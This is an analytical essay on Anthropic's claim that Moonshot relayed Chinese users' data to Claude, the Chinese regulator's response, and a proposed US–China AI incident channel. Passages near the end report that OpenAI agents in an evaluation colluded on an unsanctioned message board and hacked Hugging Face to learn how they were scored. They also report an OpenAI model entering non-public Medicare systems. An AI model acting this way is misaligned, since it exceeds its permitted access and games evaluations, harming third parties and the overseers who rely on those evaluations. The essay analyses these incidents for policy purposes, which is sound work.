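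The claim about training rests partly on an unusual type of request. Claude's replies to software contain a coded reference to its reasoning instead of the reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. An ordinary customer would have little reason to do this, and such requests would leave a distinctive trail in the logs.

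However, outsiders cannot check that trail. Anthropic lists web domains, an internet address and app file names for a network of fake dating apps in the same report, but nothing comparable for Moonshot. Its "high confidence" in naming the companies does not cover some details, such as the CCTV user's link to the PLA.

Anthropic also competes with Moonshot, whose cheaper models were winning American customers. A story about Chinese secrets leaking through Kimi would hurt Moonshot with buyers in China and the United States. According to Why Times, Anthropic had already complained to Congress twice in 2026 about Chinese distillation.

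Anthropic's relations with the administration were more complicated. In June, President Trump told Axios that he had come to see the company as a national security threat, though relations had since improved. Anthropic therefore had a reason to please Washington, and confirming the charge about Fable would have been an easy way to do it, but the account it published fits that charge badly. It also admitted that people linked to China's military had used Claude for weapons work, and that it did not know what Moonshot had told its customers. A company inventing a story would probably have left these things out. Exaggeration is more likely than invention, especially where Anthropic describes what users knew or what Moonshot intended.

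The agencies' advisory lends some support to the distillation charge, but it may partly repeat what Anthropic told them, since Anthropic said in February that it had passed intelligence to the American authorities. The agencies went further than Anthropic by writing that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, as Defense One reported. In February Anthropic had reported no evidence that the government directly coordinated them, but the government could have known about the campaigns without doing so.

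Moonshot's records would be the best check on the relaying, and China's internet regulator may be able to demand them. The companies whose passwords the engineer exposed could also help. If Anthropic told them privately which credentials it had seen, they could confirm that these were genuine and ask the engineer whether they had gone into Kimi. An outside auditor could examine the logs under a confidentiality agreement to protect the customers' data.

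Researchers can also test an online service from the outside. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to identify a model from its one-word answers to a fixed set of questions. Each model has a characteristic pattern of answers, so the test may reveal when a service sells one model and delivers another. One service that offered Kimi K2.5 gave answers that matched the older Kimi K2, apparently because it had switched off the model's reasoning rather than substituted another model. In another case, involving Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the answers pointed to a different laboratory's model.

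Such a test could detect Moonshot passing off Claude as Kimi only if Moonshot relayed the tester's own questions, and it seems to have relayed only some requests. It may also have stopped relaying requests once Anthropic published its report. The most useful results would therefore come from anyone who ran a test like this on Moonshot's service between May and July and kept the answers.

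## China's response, and whether the leak changed its view of AI

Chinese officials publicly rejected the American charge of distillation several times between July and September. None of them is known to have answered Anthropic's separate claim that Chinese users' data had reached Claude, although China's internet regulator started an investigation into it. Bessent's October remark drew even less response.

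### The official denials

In July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, a Chinese spokesperson in Washington called the claims unsubstantiated and urged US officials to recognize China's advances, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Moonshot issued no statement. Bessent threatened sanctions on 21 July. The next day, the state-run Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) quoted Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry think tank, who attributed Bessent's remarks to anxiety about China's progress.

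China issued similar denials in September. On 9 September, the day after the three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation. Mao also asked Washington to stop smearing China and to honour what the two presidents had agreed, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* (2026). The next day, the Commerce Ministry said that the charge of industrial-scale distillation had no factual or legal basis.

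Neither statement was a reply to Anthropic's report. Mao spoke the day before it came out. The ministry spoke the day it came out, but Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington, so anything the ministry said during office hours came before the American working day began. Caixin's wording makes clear that the ministry was answering US officials, although its words look like an answer to Anthropic because Caixin printed them directly under a headline about leaked user data.

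The denials would be a poor answer to the leak anyway. Officials can respond to a charge of copying by saying that Chinese AI is home-grown. But if Moonshot relayed its customers' requests, those harmed include Chinese companies and probably someone in the PLA, and Beijing has its own reasons to find out what happened.

Moonshot issued a statement on 12 September, two days after Anthropic's report, but it did not mention Claude, Anthropic or user data. The company said that online claims about its founder and employees were malicious inventions and that it had gone to the police, according to National Business Daily's *月之暗面：网传关于创始人及员工的信息系恶意造谣* (2026). The Paper's *月之暗面：网传关于创始人及员工的信息纯属虚构* (2026) says the rumours linked the founder, Yang Zhilin, and staff to an unspecified controversy. The rumours may have had nothing to do with the leak.

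### The regulator's investigation

The Information, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported on 22 September that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Jing Yang, one of the two reporters, wrote that the CAC had summoned all seven companies in Anthropic's report, then quickly focused on these two because of the examples Anthropic gave. According to Sputnik's summary of the press reports, CAC staff went to both companies' offices and questioned executives and employees to judge how serious the leak was.

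The CAC has not announced the investigation, and the other outlets that covered it were repeating The Information's story. Stan notes that neither company had commented. So the evidence for the investigation is one well-sourced report, which is good but not conclusive.

If the report is right, the choice of targets suggests that the CAC cared less about how many people were affected than about whether the data concerned the Chinese state and its important companies. Sputnik says the government feared that military, police and corporate data had been exposed to the Americans. Anthropic's examples closely match those categories. Moonshot's case involved the CCTV archive and the engineer's credentials, and DeepSeek's involved the police case management system and the technology company's documents. Xiaomi also sent customers' data to Claude, but many of those customers were probably outside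 China, and Xiaomi is not a focus of the investigation.

The CAC also appears to have learned of the problem from Anthropic. If it had found the relaying through its own monitoring, it would have had little reason to begin by calling in every company on an American firm's list. The investigation shows that officials thought Anthropic's account plausible enough to check, though they may not have accepted it. During the same weeks, other parts of the government were calling American accusations baseless.

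The CAC could do a lot of damage to both companies. Stan explains that it licenses AI services for the domestic market and can order products withdrawn without going to court. The timing was particularly bad for Moonshot, because National Business Daily had reported in July that the company was planning talks on a funding round ahead of a stock market listing. That may be one reason for Moonshot's silence. Admitting the relaying would help the regulator's case, while a public denial could hurt the company if the CAC later found evidence of the relaying.

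No finding or penalty had become public by early December, which is not very surprising after ten weeks. When the CAC investigated the ride-hailing company Didi in 2021, it took about a year to impose a fine of just over 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). The lack of an announced review is more notable, because the CAC announced its review of Didi and had the company's app removed from app stores within days. Announcing a review here would have meant confirming, shortly before Xi's state visit to the United States, that an American company might hold Chinese military data.

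*IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that other Chinese AI companies began their own audits after the investigation became known. No new Chinese rule on data security or foreign models has been publicly linked to the leak. Two earlier steps were not consequences of it. Alibaba barred its employees from using Claude Code from 10 July, and by then the Commerce Ministry had spent a month discussing limits on foreigners' access to the best Chinese models, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

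### Which Chinese rules relaying could breach

The Israeli news site ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026) says Chinese authorities are asking how the information reached Claude and whether anyone broke the country's rules on data transfers. The press reports do not name the laws the CAC has in mind, but several Chinese laws could apply, and they protect different things.

The Chinese rule that most closely fits the alleged conduct is in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must protect what its users type and must not unlawfully give it to others. The rule covers ordinary text as well as secrets, and it applies whether or not the recipient is foreign. If Anthropic's account is accurate and Moonshot had no permission from its customers, this would probably be the easiest breach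 to prove.

The *Personal Information Protection Law* of 2021 adds conditions when information about identifiable people leaves China. The company must tell those people who the foreign recipient is and what it will do with the information, and must normally get their separate consent. It also needs a security assessment by the CAC, an official certification, or a standard contract with the recipient. In 2024 the CAC exempted many small transfers from this last requirement, but the exemption for small numbers of people does not cover sensitive personal information, which includes a person's movements.

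The CCTV archive recorded one person's movements. Moonshot is very unlikely to have met the conditions for sending it abroad. It was allegedly using fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, so it can hardly have signed a standard contract with Anthropic. Serious violations of the law carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

China has enforced these conditions against a much more conventional transfer, in which a company sent data to its own parent under its own name. In September 2025 the authorities announced a penalty for the Shanghai arm of the fashion company Dior, which had sent customers' details to its headquarters in France without any of the three clearances. It had also failed to inform the customers properly or obtain their separate consent.

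The engineer's code and passwords are mostly not personal information, so the relevant law is the *Data Security Law*, also from 2021, which restricts exports of "important data". The CAC defines this as data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked or was obtained illegally. A company needs a CAC security assessment before sending such data abroad, and the maximum fine for a serious violation is 10 million yuan.

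Moonshot might have a defence on this point, because the 2024 rules do not require a company to submit data for assessment as important data unless the authorities have told it that the data is important or have published a category that includes it. Moonshot could argue that nobody had classified the engineer's material, or that it forwarded requests automatically without knowing what was in them. The second argument would not help it much on other points, since a company that forwards everything unread has not protected its users' text.

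Military data is even more complicated because the *Data Security Law* leaves its protection to rules made by the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The CAC can question Moonshot about the CCTV archive, but the military may insist on dealing with the military user itself.

That user could be in more trouble than Moonshot if the archive contained state secrets. Under the *Law on Guarding State Secrets*, revised in 2024, information becomes a state secret when an authority classifies it through a set procedure, and nobody may send it over the internet without approved protection. A soldier who uploaded classified footage to a commercial chatbot would have broken that rule even if a Kimi model in Beijing had answered. Relaying the material made the consequences worse by putting it on an American company's computers. Anthropic does not say that any of the material was classified.

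Chinese regulators might also object to the answers Moonshot's customers received, even if no request had contained anything sensitive. China requires public AI services to register with the authorities, partly so that officials can check how the models handle political questions. In a 2024 technical document, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies that build a service on someone else's model to use a registered one. Since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Moonshot's customers were presumably getting answers from an unregistered foreign model. It is not known whether Moonshot screened those answers.

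三村 (2026), in *中国がDeepSeek・Kimiのを調査か*, considers the case alongside the Taiwanese government's warning about DeepSeek. Governments outside China have worried for some time that people who use Chinese chatbots are sending their data to Beijing. Relaying raises a similar worry for Chinese regulators, that their own users' data is going abroad. Those users had less chance to avoid the risk because they had chosen a domestic product.

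### Responses to Bessent's October statement

There is no record of China's foreign ministry, the Commerce Ministry, Moonshot or Anthropic responding to Bessent's remark about Kimi's data. The closest thing to a Chinese reply came from 观察者网, which said in a headline that Bessent had "smeared" Chinese models by accusing them of theft. The headline was about his accusation of distillation, not his claim about data.

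The date may partly explain China's silence. Axios published the interview on 3 October, during China's National Day holiday, when the foreign ministry usually suspends its daily briefings. By the time they resumed, reporters had other things to ask about. The Kimi remark was also only one sentence in Axios's article, and most of the international coverage was about Iran, the economy or the proposed talks.

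Even so, Chinese state media answered Bessent's sanctions threat in July within a day, and they had the rest of October to answer this claim. But an official rebuttal would have been awkward. A spokesperson would have needed to know what the CAC had found before saying that no military data reached Anthropic, and any denial would have drawn attention to the claim inside China. The silence is therefore poor evidence of whether weapons plans leaked or whether the Chinese had "realized" anything.

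Anthropic had its own reasons not to comment on the weapons plans. It would have had to contradict a senior official using its own evidence if Bessent was wrong, or disclose more about what it had read in other people's requests if he was right.

### Whether the leak made Beijing "realize" anything

Bessent's second step holds only if Beijing came to see AI as more powerful than it had thought, and the Kimi incident was at least part of the reason. The dates cast doubt on both conditions.

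| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Bessent says the two governments are discussing AI guardrails | 119 before |
| Early July | Reuters reports a month of Commerce Ministry meetings on restricting access to top Chinese models | About 65 before |
| 21 July | Reuters reports that the two countries plan AI talks for September | 51 before |
| About 3 August | The 60 days Bessent reportedly named begin | 38 before |
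| 10 September | Anthropic publishes its report | 0 |
| 20 September | Bessent puts the notification mechanism to Chinese officials | 10 after |
| 22 September | The Information reports the CAC investigation | 12 after |
| 2 October | Bessent gives the interview | 22 after |

Almost two thirds of Bessent's 60 days had passed before the leak became public. Beijing could have learned of it earlier, perhaps from American officials in private, but there is no sign that it did, and the CAC's decision to summon all seven companies suggests that it was working from the published report. The leak also cannot be why China agreed to the September talks, because the two sides had planned them by July.

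A change in China's view of AI in early August would fit the release of Kimi K3 better than the leak. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights on 27 July, a week before the 60 days began. Bessent's most explicit statement on the subject, that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", is about models like K3 and has no obvious connection with a leak.

If Moonshot was using Claude to answer its customers, then some of the quality people saw in Kimi came from an American model. An official who learned this should have thought less of Kimi, or at least become less sure how good it was. Any lesson about AI's power would instead have been about Claude and the size of the American lead. Bessent had cited that lead in May, Lawder reported, as the reason for Beijing's interest in guardrails.

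Beijing probably had not underestimated its own models, either. By July the Commerce Ministry was meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' access to their strongest systems, including some they had not yet released. The motive may have been commercial rather than fear of what the models could do, but either motive suggests that officials thought the models were valuable. When K3 came out, the state news agency Xinhua reported that its overall intelligence was close to that of the world's leading closed models, as Global Times mentioned in its reply to Bessent.

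American models had caused alarm before September too. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 7 July that Chinese officials were meeting companies to lock down access, days after Anthropic's model Mythos had rattled cyber defences. The timing does not prove that Mythos prompted the meetings, but Mythos is a more natural explanation for a new respect for AI's power than the Kimi leak, because its capabilities were what caused concern.

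China's interest in the dangers of AI goes back further still. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In April 2025 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Governments can make such statements without acting on them, and Chinese policy has mostly favoured rapid development. But the statements make it hard to argue that the leadership first noticed the technology's power in the summer of 2026.

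The danger of a leak is also different from the danger of a powerful model. The harm from a leak depends on what the data contains and who receives it, so the CCTV archive would have been just as compromising if the user had uploaded it to a foreign email account or storage service with no AI in it. A dangerous model can do harm without receiving any secrets, for example by finding flaws in software or helping someone build a weapon.

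After a leak, officials would probably find out what was lost, punish those responsible and keep sensitive work away from foreign systems. If they were worried about a model's power, they would probably test what it can do, limit its release and plan for accidents. The only steps the CAC has reportedly taken since September are visiting offices, questioning staff and assessing the exposure, which all fit a response to a leak. None of the accounts of the investigation mentions tests of Claude's or Kimi's abilities.

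The Chinese spy chief's September warning about AI and political stability adds a third worry. Even a chatbot that isn't very capable can trouble the Communist Party by telling people things that censors would have removed. Relaying would raise this worry if it gave Chinese users an American model's unfiltered answers. The warning and the leak came in the same month, but nothing public connects them, and the Party's concern with controlling information is much older than either.

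Beijing could still have learned something about AI's power from the leak. The CCTV user was asking a model to judge a person's behaviour from hundreds of cameras' worth of video, which would take human analysts a long time. An official reading about that request might have been struck by how useful AI had become to the security services, and by how much a foreign company could learn if it received such requests in bulk. The engineer's case shows how far AI had spread into the systems of state-owned companies. That is more a lesson about dependence than about what the model could do, but a speaker in an interview could easily call it "powerful".

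Alternatively, Anthropic's report may have impressed Chinese officials for reasons that had little to do with Kimi. Most of its 154 pages are about other misuse of Claude, including the Chinese weapons work. Officials who read it to learn about the leak would have seen many examples of what Claude could do. Bessent might then have attributed their reaction to the leak, the most memorable Chinese case in the report.

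Bessent met He Lifeng's side ten days after the report came out, and a Chinese official may have told him privately that the Kimi case had been a shock. None of the printed accounts has him attributing the claim to such a conversation. He also had an interest in presenting China as newly alarmed, because he was trying to show that his talks were making progress. Without a Chinese account of those meetings, the public record supports at most the conclusion that the leak worried the authorities about their data and perhaps strengthened an existing concern about AI.

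## The US–China warning system, and whether the Kimi case is an argument for it

Bessent's third step, his prediction that Beijing would agree to a notification mechanism, was already partly out of date when Axios published it on 3 October. China had publicly agreed to a channel for AI incidents on 26 September. But the two governments had not settled how to use it, and their public statements were still vague about that when their presidents met in Shenzhen in November.

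### From "shared risks" to an incident channel

On 16 September, four days before he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told Axios in a statement that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks". The talks would cover open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Curi and Caputo saw this as a possible opening, because the administration had flatly rejected AI companies' calls to slow down development. China's foreign ministry was also resisting those calls. That week it warned against "fear-mongering" and said that everyone should promote open and inclusive AI development. The ministry did not sound newly alarmed by China's own models, though officials may talk differently in private.

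At the talks on 20 September, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc reported that Bessent presented it as a way of communicating rather than anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks left out export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

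The Chinese side said little. Its trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI. Xinhua listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes China's account of Xi's meeting with Trump, according to which the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and should jointly prevent its misuse. Both governments included the incident channel in the lists of results they published as the visit ended.

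The two lists are almost identical on AI. Each announces a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use that name. The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still uses "AI".

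Neither text uses Bessent's word "notification". A government can choose whether to use a communication channel, but a notification mechanism suggests that it should send a warning when something serious happens. China has accepted a channel in writing, but it is not known to have accepted any duty to warn.

### Why Axios wrote that Bessent "plans to propose" it

Brown wrote on 3 October that Bessent "plans to propose" a notification process, but the same article mentions that Bessent had already discussed "a proposal for an AI incident communication channel" with He Lifeng before Xi's visit. Axios had also reported the agreement itself a week earlier. If International Business Times is right that the interview took place on 2 October, an old recording doesn't explain the discrepancy.

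More likely, Bessent was talking about the rules for using the channel. By October the governments had agreed to set up a channel, but not when either should use it, what a message should contain or how the other side should reply. He could still have been planning to propose those terms at the exchange due in November. RIA Novosti's translation fits this only partly, because in it he still expects to agree on the channel itself. Either he or the reporters may have described the progress of the talks imprecisely.

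On any of these readings, predicting that Beijing would agree to something like this was not bold, because China had made the main political decision before Bessent publicly connected it with Kimi.

### The November speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent next described the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the United States wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple" from China, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). On AI, he said the new dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, reported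 that he also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. In October, Axios had described this channel as a plan.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority among the subjects. But China's commerce and science ministries had separately proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export-control list. They said this would address the risk of AI escaping control or spreading improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

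Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reported that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to set minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

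Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, as Voice of America reported in November 2026 in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, which is a reason for caution about his October account of what Beijing thought. He was present for much of this diplomacy and may report private remarks accurately, but China's published texts repeatedly commit it to less than he describes.

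The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not report that the channel had opened. It is also unclear whether the meeting counted as the November exchange that both governments had promised, since two days earlier they had still not announced a separate date for one. The dispute over chips also continued. Washington tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the presidents met, and analysts told CNA that the new curbs could test the détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

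### What the two governments have left open

Stanciuc described the September proposal as covering incidents serious enough to count as national security events. That phrase doesn't specify whose security. A leak of Chinese military data threatens China's security and may improve America's, so an American official judging by American interests would see no reason to report it.

It is also unclear which models the arrangement covers. In EconoTimes' paraphrase of the November speech, either government could alert the other to a serious incident involving "its" models. If Bessent meant that, each government would report on models from its own country. That would work when a company loses control of its own system, but not when someone uses a freely downloadable model in an attack, because the model's country of origin may be the last to learn of it.

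Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated it, but they are mainly economic officials and neither runs his country's cyber defences. In China, the CAC, the intelligence services and the PLA could each claim the job. A further difficulty for the US is that its government depends on AI companies to tell it what has gone wrong. Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of models were voluntary, though he said the administration could intervene if a laboratory went ahead despite safety concerns.

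The public statements also don't cover what should happen after a warning. The recipient might have to confirm receipt, investigate, or keep the details secret. It might disbelieve the warning, or use a description of a weakness to attack the sender.

A warning line also helps only if the other side answers, and China has refused contact in a crisis before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. Beijing may treat an AI channel differently.

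### What analysts expect of it

Most published assessments compare the channel with Cold War arrangements. Lonergan treats it as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so reduces the chance of accidental escalation. She points out that it has no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. This makes it easier to accept, because neither side gives up much, but it also makes the channel easier to ignore.

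The closest precedent is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, created under a 1987 US–Soviet agreement. The American and Russian centres exchange standard notifications around the clock, mostly about arms control agreements. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) sees merit in copying them, partly because agreeing on a short standard message would force each government to think about its own procedures. But she argues that this would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies. A government knows what its own missiles are doing, but the most advanced AI is in private hands, and the public learned of some recent hacking incidents only because the companies reported them.

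According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common understanding of how to respond, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, thought cooperation might begin with nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder it.

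Others saw more value in the talks themselves. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press in September that the mechanism set a precedent other countries might follow. After the summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

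None of these analysts is known to have cited Kimi. They mostly discuss military dangers and hacking. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes AI disrupting the command of nuclear forces or carrying out a military hacking operation, leaving the threatened government only minutes to judge whether its rival was responsible. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, the experts' proposals included putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over consequential cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Reuters published its story a week after Anthropic's report, so the Kimi case was already available as an example.

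### Case one: the Kimi relaying

If the warning system had existed when Moonshot was relaying its customers' requests to Claude, the CCTV archive alone might have justified a warning, because it could show outsiders where cameras were located near PLA facilities. The engineer's passwords might also have justified one, depending on what they gave access to.

The warning would have had to come from Washington, because Beijing seems to have learned of the relaying from Anthropic's published report. Washington would have needed to hear from Anthropic first, and Anthropic says only that it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

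An early, private warning could have let Chinese officials order Moonshot to stop and tell the affected companies to change their passwords. Anthropic did not publish those companies' names, but a confidential message could have included them. If the relayed requests date from May to July, the months for which Anthropic counted Moonshot's exchanges, at least 41 days passed between the last of them and the report. Anthropic may have needed much of that time to work out what was happening, so it is unknown how much earlier it could have sent a warning.

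Anthropic's public report achieved most of what a warning through a government channel could have. The CAC was reportedly investigating within 12 days of its publication. However, publishing the report also disclosed the information to the rest of the world.

According to Anthropic, the material DeepSeek relayed included working credentials that one user had revealed for a Russian government database. The Russian government had the most reason to want a warning about this, but a channel between Washington and Beijing would also not have reached Moscow.

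### Case two: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.) The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

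This incident is much closer to what Bessent proposed. A company had lost control of its agents, neither government is known to have ordered the attack, and it would have been hard to predict where the agents would go next. The models were American, so Washington would have had to warn Beijing. A strict threshold might still have excluded the incident, because the known victim was an American company. But Chinese developers, including Moonshot, publish open weights on Hugging Face, and they would have wanted to check that the agents had not altered their files.

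A warning would have mattered far more if the agents had got into a Chinese network. Chinese defenders would have seen an attack coming from American computers and could not have told whether it was a runaway test or a military operation. A quick message from Washington would have given them a reason to wait, and technical details to check against their own logs. They might not have believed it, since a government that had ordered such an attack could send the same message. Regular contact beforehand would help, because the recipient could compare the warning with earlier ones that had proved true.

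The weak link, as Al-Sayed points out, is between the company and its government. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. *Information Age* reported in November that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. If a close American ally waited that long to learn of an intrusion into its own systems, a warning to Beijing would not have been fast either, unless OpenAI had to report such incidents to Washington at once.

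Bessent told Axios that the September talks had covered uncontrolled agents, so he did have this kind of danger in mind. The Hugging Face break-in would have supported his argument better than Kimi, but citing it would have meant telling Americans that the most convincing reason for a warning system was an American company's mistake.

### Case three: a non-state group with an open-weight model

Bessent also said he worried that criminals or terrorists might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. Suppose a criminal group downloads a Chinese open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing harmful requests and uses it to break into American power companies. The group runs the model on its own computers, so the developer in China sees none of this. The victims and the security firms they hire would probably be the first to know.

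If each government reports only on its own country's models, Beijing would have to give a warning about an attack it had not noticed. The broader September wording, which covers AI incidents that affect national security, would let Washington give the warning instead. Investigators also might not know which model the group had used, and so which country it came from.

A message could still help. Beijing might know the group, or be able to arrest members in China. It could also tell Washington that the attackers did not work for the Chinese state, which would matter if the attack looked like a military operation. The developer could make its next model harder to misuse in the same way. But nobody could recall the copies already downloaded, and other groups could keep using them.

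Measures taken before release would do more about this danger than warnings sent after an attack. The testing methods that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover are one such measure, and China's proposed export controls may be another. The notification mechanism is mainly a way to avoid blaming the wrong government when the threat is the one he described most vividly, a strong Chinese model without guardrails that anyone can import.

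### The case for drawing the mechanism from the leak

The leak supports one version of Bessent's argument, which is that AI failures can cross borders and the country harmed may be the last to find out. When Moonshot relayed a request, the customer's data reached an American company within moments. That company found out what was happening, apparently before the Chinese authorities did, and Washington had no established AI channel for telling them.

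There is a precedent in nuclear safety. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross a border. A government can become more willing to accept rules when it is embarrassed at having learned of a problem from an outsider, and something similar may have happened in Beijing in September.

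The comparison with Chernobyl is limited, though. The fallout threatened Sweden, so Sweden had an obvious interest in a duty to warn. Moonshot exposed Chinese customers' data, and the United States lost only Claude's answers, so a warning to Beijing would have protected only China.

The best reply to this is that a government might send warnings it gained nothing from in order to receive others later. An American app could just as easily save money by secretly relaying its customers' questions to a cheap Chinese model. Only the Chinese company would then see what was arriving, and the US government would want to know. This is plausible because Chinese models' low prices already attract American businesses.

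The governments had planned their September talks before Anthropic's report, but Bessent's specific proposal became public ten days after it, so the Kimi case could have shaped the proposal or made He Lifeng's side more willing to listen. No official besides Bessent is known to have said that it did.

### Where the inference is weak

If Anthropic's account is right, Moonshot relayed the requests on purpose. Bessent described a process for when something goes wrong with AI, but here the technology worked as intended. The usual remedy for corporate misconduct is a regulator with the power to punish it, and China already has one.

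Deliberate acts can still fall within the mechanism, however, since Bessent counts terrorists' misuse of models among the risks. From Beijing's point of view, a company's secret transfer of military data is an incident whatever the company intended. But if the mechanism covered every such transfer, it would also have to cover many ordinary data breaches, and officials who receive frequent minor warnings may overlook a serious one. The Kimi case might justify a warning because of what the CCTV archive contained, rather than because AI was involved.

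The leak also ran through Moonshot's online service, whereas Bessent worried mainly about models people can download. He could fairly answer that his September statement covered both kinds. But Moonshot could stop the relaying with a single decision, and Anthropic could block the accounts, while nobody has comparable control over downloaded weights. So even if a warning about Kimi's online service is useful, that gives little reason to expect a warning about Kimi's weights to be useful too.

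The leak also doesn't show how powerful Kimi is, because Claude wrote the answers. Someone could still defend the warning system on the grounds that two governments might want to warn each other about leaks however capable the models are. That defence relies only on data having crossed a border, and leaves out Bessent's second step, that Beijing learned something about AI's power. It is a better argument than his, but it supports a narrower system, closer to an exchange of data breach notices than to an emergency line for dangerous AI.

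The hardest objection to answer is that a government has good reason to say nothing when it discovers that a rival's secrets are leaking. A warning would stop the leak and tell the rival what the government had seen. There is no evidence that American agencies obtained or used the data from Moonshot's customers, but they would obviously have wanted to know where the PLA's cameras were and whom its people were watching.

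Governments sometimes warn their adversaries. American officials said they had warned Iran before the bombing in Kerman in January 2024, and Russia before the attack on a concert hall near Moscow that March. In both cases a third party was about to kill civilians, and Washington had nothing to gain by keeping quiet. The Hugging Face break-in and the criminal group with a downloaded model are more like those cases than the Kimi leak is, because Washington and Beijing would both want the danger to end. Washington could have benefited from keeping quiet about the Kimi leak.

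A company can take the choice away from the government by publishing what it knows, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic had its own reasons to expose Moonshot, and a company whose customer or partner had caused a leak might not have any. According to 張's account of the interview, Bessent called it very helpful that Kimi sent data back. If he meant helpful to the United States, Beijing has little reason to think Washington would have used a warning system to stop the data transfer.
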